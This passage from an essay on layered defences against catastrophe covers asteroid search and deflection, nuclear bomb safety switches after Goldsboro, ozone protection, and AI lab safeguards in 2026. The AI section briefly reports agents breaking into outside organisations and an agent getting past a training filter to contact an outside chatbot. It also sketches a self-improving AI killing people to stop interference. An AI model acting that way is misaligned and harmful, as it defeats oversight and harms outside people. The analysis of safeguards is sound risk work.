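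Planners should therefore ask what it would cost to halve each number. The next unit of effort should often go to a weak layer, because nobody has yet done the easy work there. Suppose the first halving in any layer costs $10 million and each further halving there costs twice as much as the last. Spending $70 million on one layer then pays for three halvings and cuts the risk to an eighth, while spreading the same money over all three layers pays for five and cuts it to one thirty-second.

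However, the weakest layer is sometimes weak because little can be done to strengthen it. If a large asteroid hits the Earth, the damage is global almost at once, so g is close to 100% and very hard to reduce. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues would spend the money on deflecting asteroids and securing food supplies instead.

One event can also weaken several defences at once. In the deadliest accident in aviation history, two airliners collided on a runway. Planes normally used separate routes for taxiing and take-off, but the airport was too congested for this because a terrorist attack at another airport had diverted traffic there. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues therefore recommend reducing background dangers such as regional wars, which might never cause extinction themselves but would make it harder for countries to cooperate against something that could.

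Their formula covers only extinction, so an AI takeover that left people alive but permanently powerless would count as a success for the resilience layer.

### Finding an asteroid and moving one

In April 2014 the former astronaut Ed Lu said that only "blind luck" was preventing an asteroid from destroying a city. Lu had co-founded the B612 Foundation, which wanted to build a space telescope to search for asteroids. According to the foundation's *B612 Press Conference at the Seattle Museum of Flight* (2014), a network built to detect nuclear tests had recorded 26 explosions of several kilotons or more since 2001, all caused by asteroids that nobody had detected in advance.

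In *Hit Me*, Koberlein thought B612 was sensationalizing the danger, because most of the Earth's surface has no city on it. If an asteroid big enough to destroy a city arrived once a century, and cities covered 1% of the surface, one would hit a city about every 10,000 years. Lu was still right that nobody had built a defense against asteroids. *Video evidence of 26 atom-bomb-scale asteroid impacts since 2000* (2014) reported that the foundation planned to launch its telescope, Sentinel, in 2018 and expected it to track more than 200,000 asteroids in its first year. The foundation never raised enough money for the telescope.

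By then astronomers had found most of the asteroids that could threaten civilisation. In 1998 NASA set out to find 90% of the near-Earth asteroids at least a kilometre across, and reached that goal around 2010. The search was cheap. NASA's inspector general reported that the agency's annual budget for this work was $4 million in 2009 and $40 million in 2014.

Toby Ord's book *The Precipice* (2020) gives the figures in the first two rows of this table. The last row combines the share of asteroids at least 140 metres across that astronomers had found by 2025 with NASA's estimate that one of this size hits the Earth about once in 20,000 years.

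| Diameter | Share found | Chance of an impact in an average century | Chance in the next century, given the search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Over 10 km | Over 99% | 1 in 1.5 million | Under 1 in 150 million |
| 1 to 10 km | About 95% | 1 in 6,000 | 1 in 120,000 |
| 140 m or more | About 45% | 1 in 200 | About 1 in 360 |

The last column describes what people now know, because the search did not change any asteroid's path. The asteroids that astronomers found to be harmless would have missed the Earth even if nobody had looked. If the search had found one on a collision course, people would have had time to act, but they would still have needed a way to deflect it.

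NASA tested a way to deflect asteroids on 26 September 2022 by crashing its DART spacecraft into Dimorphos. This asteroid is about 160 metres across, orbits a larger one, and posed no threat to the Earth. The mission cost about $325 million. Dimorphos had taken 11 hours and 55 minutes to complete an orbit, and the crash shortened this by 33 minutes. NASA would have counted a change of 73 seconds as a success.

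A small push needs time to work. If a spacecraft changes an asteroid's speed by one centimetre a second, the asteroid drifts about 315 kilometres from its old position in a year. It takes twenty years to drift as far as the Earth's radius. (Orbital effects often make the displacement larger, but warning time matters just as much.)

Detection and deflection both have to work to stop an asteroid, so neither is a backup for the other. If astronomers find 90% of dangerous asteroids in time and engineers can deflect 80% of those, they stop 72%. Finding every dangerous asteroid would stop none of them without a spacecraft to deflect them, though it might allow people to evacuate.

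Asteroid 2024 YR4, which is about 60 metres across, shows how knowledge of a danger can change while the danger stays the same. A telescope in Chile discovered it on 27 December 2024, two days after its closest approach to the Earth. By 18 February 2025, NASA estimated a 3.1% chance that it would hit the Earth in December 2032. Within a week, further observations had reduced this estimate almost to zero.

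The chance rose before it fell because of how astronomers narrow down an orbit. Suppose they know only that an asteroid will cross the Earth's path somewhere along a strip a million kilometres long. The Earth is about 12,700 kilometres wide and takes up 1.3% of the strip, so the chance of a collision is 1.3%. If better measurements shorten the strip to 400,000 kilometres and the Earth is still inside it, the chance rises to 3.2%. It drops to zero once the strip no longer includes the Earth.

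Congress told NASA in 2005 to find 90% of the asteroids at least 140 metres across by 2020, but NASA missed the deadline by a wide margin. NASA has been aiming to launch a new infrared telescope, NEO Surveyor, as early as September 2027, at a development cost of about $1.2 billion. The search should reach 90% roughly a decade after launch. Until then, whether a medium-sized asteroid arrives without warning is still largely a matter of chance. The search has gone well so far partly because orbits are predictable, no industry profits from asteroids, and one country could pay for most of the work without anyone else's agreement.

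### The switch at Goldsboro

On 24 January 1961, a B-52 bomber carrying two hydrogen bombs, each with a yield of about four megatons, broke apart over Goldsboro, North Carolina. *The final switch* (Wellerstein, 2013) describes how close one of them came to exploding. As the aircraft twisted, it pulled out the pin that kept the bomb's generator from starting. The bomb then behaved as if it had been dropped on a target. Its pressure switches operated, its parachute opened, its batteries came on, and when it hit the ground it sent a firing signal. The signal did not set off the bomb because a switch controlled from the cockpit was still set to "safe".

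The bomb had four safety mechanisms. One did not work in the air and the break-up defeated two others, according to the Los Angeles Times' *H-bomb nearly detonated on East Coast in 1961, author writes* (2013). The last, a switch, was a barrier that worked, but it was luck that no stray current had moved it. Engineers at Sandia, the laboratory responsible for the bomb's safety systems, knew of about thirty incidents in which switches of this type had operated by accident. Nobody can calculate a conditional probability from that number without also knowing how many times the switches had stayed put.

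The second bomb shows how fragile the switch was. The National Security Archive's *New Details on the 1961 Goldsboro Nuclear Accident* (2014) reports that the impact turned the switch's indicator to "armed". But it also broke the contacts, and the bomb's high-voltage battery had never started because the parachute had not opened, so this bomb was not close to exploding.

Earlier American bombs had a much better barrier. Crews kept the nuclear material in a separate capsule and inserted it shortly before use, so a crash could not cause a nuclear explosion while the capsule was out. In the late 1950s the military, fearing a surprise attack, adopted bombs with the material sealed inside. Designers then had to rely on switches and on their assumptions about accidents. They expected a fire to melt the solder and cut the circuits, and *The History of Nuclear Weapon Safety Devices* (Plummer and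 Greenwood, 1998) describes this as expecting the accident itself to make a safety device. When Sandia's engineers burned circuit boards, some melted and formed new connections that could carry current to the wrong place. The engineers displayed the results in a "burned board room" for visiting officials.

In 1968 Carl Walske, the chairman of the committee that linked the military with the Atomic Energy Commission, set limits on the chance that a nuclear weapon would explode by accident. His letter, quoted in *The Enhanced Nuclear Detonation Safety Theme* (Wolfgang, 2012), limited that chance to one in a billion over a weapon's lifetime in normal conditions, and to one in a million in an accident such as a crash or a fire. The second limit is a cap, set in advance, on the probability of catastrophe given that an accident has occurred.

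The accident record could not show that any weapon met the safety standard. American nuclear weapons were involved in 32 accidents between 1950 and 1980 without a nuclear explosion, which at the 95% confidence level rules out only a chance of explosion above about 9% per accident. The evidence is even weaker than that figure suggests, because many of the early bombs had no nuclear material inside. Testing could not have shown it either, because, as Wolfgang explains, engineers would have had to test tens or hundreds of thousands of parts, more than they would ever build.

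They designed two safety systems instead, each with no more than a 1 in 1,000 chance of failing, and placed them in series. The main device is a "strong link", a tough mechanical switch that blocks power from the parts that set off the explosion. It lets power through only if it receives a particular pattern, often of 24 pulses, and a wrong pulse usually locks it permanently. If each pulse can take one of two forms, a random sequence would match a 24-pulse pattern about once in 17 million tries. A crash is very unlikely to reproduce the pattern, although it can imitate a bomb's normal fall.

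No switch can survive every fire, so each weapon also has a "weak link", such as a capacitor that the bomb needs in order to detonate, made of material that melts well before the strong link fails. A hotter fire disables the bomb sooner. The arrangement works only if both parts are exposed to the same heat. Plummer and Greenwood concede that in the first generation the parts were sometimes too far apart, and a local hot spot could have destroyed the strong link first.

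The two systems in series meet Walske's limit of one in a million only if they fail independently.

*One in a Million, Given the Accident* (Weaver 2014) explains why these changes took decades. Commanders worried that every extra safety switch was another part that could stop a weapon from working in a war. Many people also thought the existing methods were good enough because no weapon had ever gone off by accident. In the mid-1970s, a Sandia review could not establish how unsafe some weapons might be in an accident. Senior officials decided they could carry on with more studies and gradual improvements because there was no accidental explosion on record. By 1990, only half the stockpile had the new safety design.

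The military reduced the danger much faster by changing how it used the bombs. It stopped its routine flights with nuclear weapons the day after the crash near Thule in January 1968, which made accidents less frequent without any change to the bombs.

The outcome still depends partly on luck. In 2008 a maintenance crew at a missile silo in Wyoming discovered that a fire had gone unnoticed for five days. It had destroyed cables leading to the missile but left the warhead undamaged. Strong links also don't prevent false warnings or deliberate launches, or limit the size of the American and Russian arsenals, which no treaty has limited since New START expired.

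A single accidental explosion would not have been an existential catastrophe, but a 1959 Sandia study warned that commanders might mistake one for the start of a war. Better safety devices remove one way for a war to begin.

The improvement was possible because the people who worried about safety had some independence from the people who wanted the weapons ready. The weapons laboratories belonged to a civilian department, and Sandia set up a group to assess safety separately from its designers. The people assessing safety could also see and burn the parts they were worried about.

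### Chlorine, bromine and the ozone layer

Manufacturers began using chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) around 1930 because they were stable and did not poison people or catch fire. For more than forty years nobody considered what their chlorine might do high in the atmosphere. In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland argued that the chlorine would destroy ozone, which shields life from ultraviolet radiation. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues call this kind of danger latent, meaning that many people do something harmful without knowing it.

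In his 1995 Nobel lecture, Paul Crutzen concluded that humanity had been extremely lucky that ozone depletion was not far worse. Bromine is almost a hundred times as dangerous to ozone as chlorine, atom for atom. He thought that if industry had built its products around bromine compounds, a catastrophic ozone hole would have appeared everywhere and in every season during the 1970s, probably before scientists knew enough to identify the cause.

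By the working definition, Crutzen's case involves more luck than the difficulty of making nuclear bombs does. The chemistry was fixed, but companies could have chosen a different product. They did make some bromine compounds for fire extinguishers, and nobody preferred chlorine in order to protect the ozone layer.

People used the time luck had given them to protect the ozone layer. The British Antarctic Survey had been measuring ozone since the 1950s, and in 1985 its scientists reported a severe loss over Antarctica each spring. Two years later governments agreed to the Montreal Protocol, which at first required only a cut in CFC production but was later amended to ban it. The treaty restricted trade with countries that stayed out, and a fund helped poorer countries pay for substitutes. It also helped that fairly few companies made CFCs, and that the largest could profit from selling the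 substitutes.

In 2009, Paul Newman and colleagues at NASA modeled what would have happened without any limits. They estimated that if production had grown by 3% a year, 17% of the world's ozone would have disappeared by 2020 and 67% by 2065. These figures probably exaggerate what the treaty itself achieved, since governments would surely have acted as the damage became obvious. But they do show what could have happened if production had continued without anyone knowing the harm. An international scientific assessment in 2022 expected ozone over most of the world to return to its 1980 level by about 2040, and over Antarctica by about 2066.

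The treaty still needs people to watch for cheating. In 2018 scientists reported that emissions of one banned CFC had been rising since about 2012, and other researchers later traced much of the increase to eastern China. Emissions fell again after the discovery. The monitoring stations had become a form of protection, but only while governments keep paying for them. When another widely used chemical has an unsuspected effect, people may not have forty years to notice it.

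### What the AI companies added in 2026

Three layers of defense work less well against AI. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues consider an AI system that rapidly improves itself and then kills people to stop them from interfering. It might become powerful in very few steps, leaving few chances to respond. It would also be trying to reach everyone, so it could anticipate shelters and other plans for survival. If this analysis is right, most of the protection has to come from prevention.

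Several companies paused some of their work after AI agents broke into outside organisations that summer. OpenAI paused some training for two weeks in August and delayed its largest planned training run for longer, according to *Path to Astra* (2026). Anthropic stopped using its riskier training environments for several weeks, as it explained in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026).

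A pause by itself only adds time. Suppose a company's next system has a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe. If the company waits three months and changes nothing, the chance is still 10% when it switches the system on. If its engineers use the three months to halve the risk, the chance is 5%. With ozone, too, the time mattered because of what people did with it.

OpenAI's next pause came closer to being a barrier because it set a condition for restarting. On 20 September an agent got past a filter during training and contacted an outside chatbot, the Press Trust of India reported. OpenAI stopped that training run and paused other work with its most capable models. According to the Associated Press, it said it would resume training only when it was confident that it had additional safeguards. OpenAI itself decides whether it has met that condition.

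Until February 2026, Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy similarly committed the company to pausing development if it lacked adequate safeguards. Semafor reported that under the new version, the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. The argument for the change is that a careful company that pauses alone may let a less careful one get ahead. But the old pledge was a barrier, and the new policy removes it when competition makes pausing hardest. The barrier had always been weak, because the company it restrained could abolish it.

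Anthropic paused some of its work in August even without the pledge. Such a pause depends on who is in charge and how they see the danger at the time, much as the response to the 1983 Soviet false alarm depended on who was on duty.

In September Dario Amodei proposed that companies let outside evaluators work inside them. Anthropic committed to doing so, and Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, promised to match the commitment. Outside evaluators help detect flaws, and they will catch more of what a company overlooks if they run their own tests instead of relying on the company's. But finding a flaw protects nobody unless somebody then fixes it or stops the release, and evaluators who can only write a report can do neither.

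Some researchers want developers to produce a safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. Joshua Clymer and colleagues set out the main options for AI in *Safety Cases* (2024). A developer could argue that a system is too weak to cause a catastrophe, that outside controls would stop it, or that it can be trusted even though it could do harm. Once people had good reason to trust a more advanced system's advice, a developer might also cite its judgment that another system is safe. The first argument will stop working as systems become more capable, and the third requires progress on alignment that nobody has yet made.

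A safety case can also become mere paperwork. In 2006 a British Nimrod patrol aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan and exploded, killing all 14 people on board. Charles Haddon-Cave, who led the official review, found that the people who prepared its safety case had assumed the aircraft was safe because it had flown for about thirty years, and had stopped looking for dangers.

A safety case becomes a barrier when someone outside the company can reject it and keep the system switched off, as a nuclear regulator can with a reactor. In early October 2026, outside evaluators at AI companies had no comparable power, so the developers still decided whether to continue.

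### The cost of protection, and the risks it invites

Protection takes money from other things, and at some point another barrier is not worth buying. Weaver reports that designers dropped some of the more ambitious safety proposals for the B61-12 bomb because of the cost and time involved. Most specialists at a 2012 workshop were not very worried about accidents with American warheads and were more concerned about command systems and security. If they were right, the money would do more good there. The formula for the three layers would lead us to expect this, because each further halving of a small risk tends to cost more than the last.

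A more troubling objection is that people who feel protected take more risks. In 1975 the economist Sam Peltzman argued that American car safety rules had saved drivers' lives but made drivers less careful, so more pedestrians died. Later research found a much smaller effect. Alma Cohen and Liran Einav, for example, concluded in 2003 that seat belts reduced deaths overall, and found no significant evidence that wearing them made drivers more reckless.

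How drivers respond to safety devices is a poor guide to how organisations do, because an organisation may adopt a safety device in order to do something more dangerous. Documents published by the National Security Archive show that in 1958 an officer briefing President Eisenhower on the new sealed bombs told him the chance of an accidental nuclear explosion "approaches zero". At the time, the Strategic Air Command was planning to keep armed bombers in the air routinely. Less than three years later, a bomber on one such flight broke up over Goldsboro.

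Suppose a device makes an accident ten times less likely to set off a bomb, and commanders respond by flying ten times as often. The bombs are safer, but the annual risk is unchanged. Walske's limit would not have prevented this, because it limited the risk from each accident but not the number of accidents. An AI company could do the same by using a better safeguard to justify releasing a more dangerous system.

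A protective technology can also create a new danger. Carl Sagan and Steven Ostro warned in 1994 that anyone able to push an asteroid away from the Earth might also be able to push one towards it. Dangerous asteroids are so rare, they argued, that misuse could be the greater risk. Their worry applies more to a permanent system for moving large asteroids than to a search for them. Telescopes can't redirect an asteroid, and if they give decades of warning, governments can wait to build a deflecting spacecraft until they know they need one.
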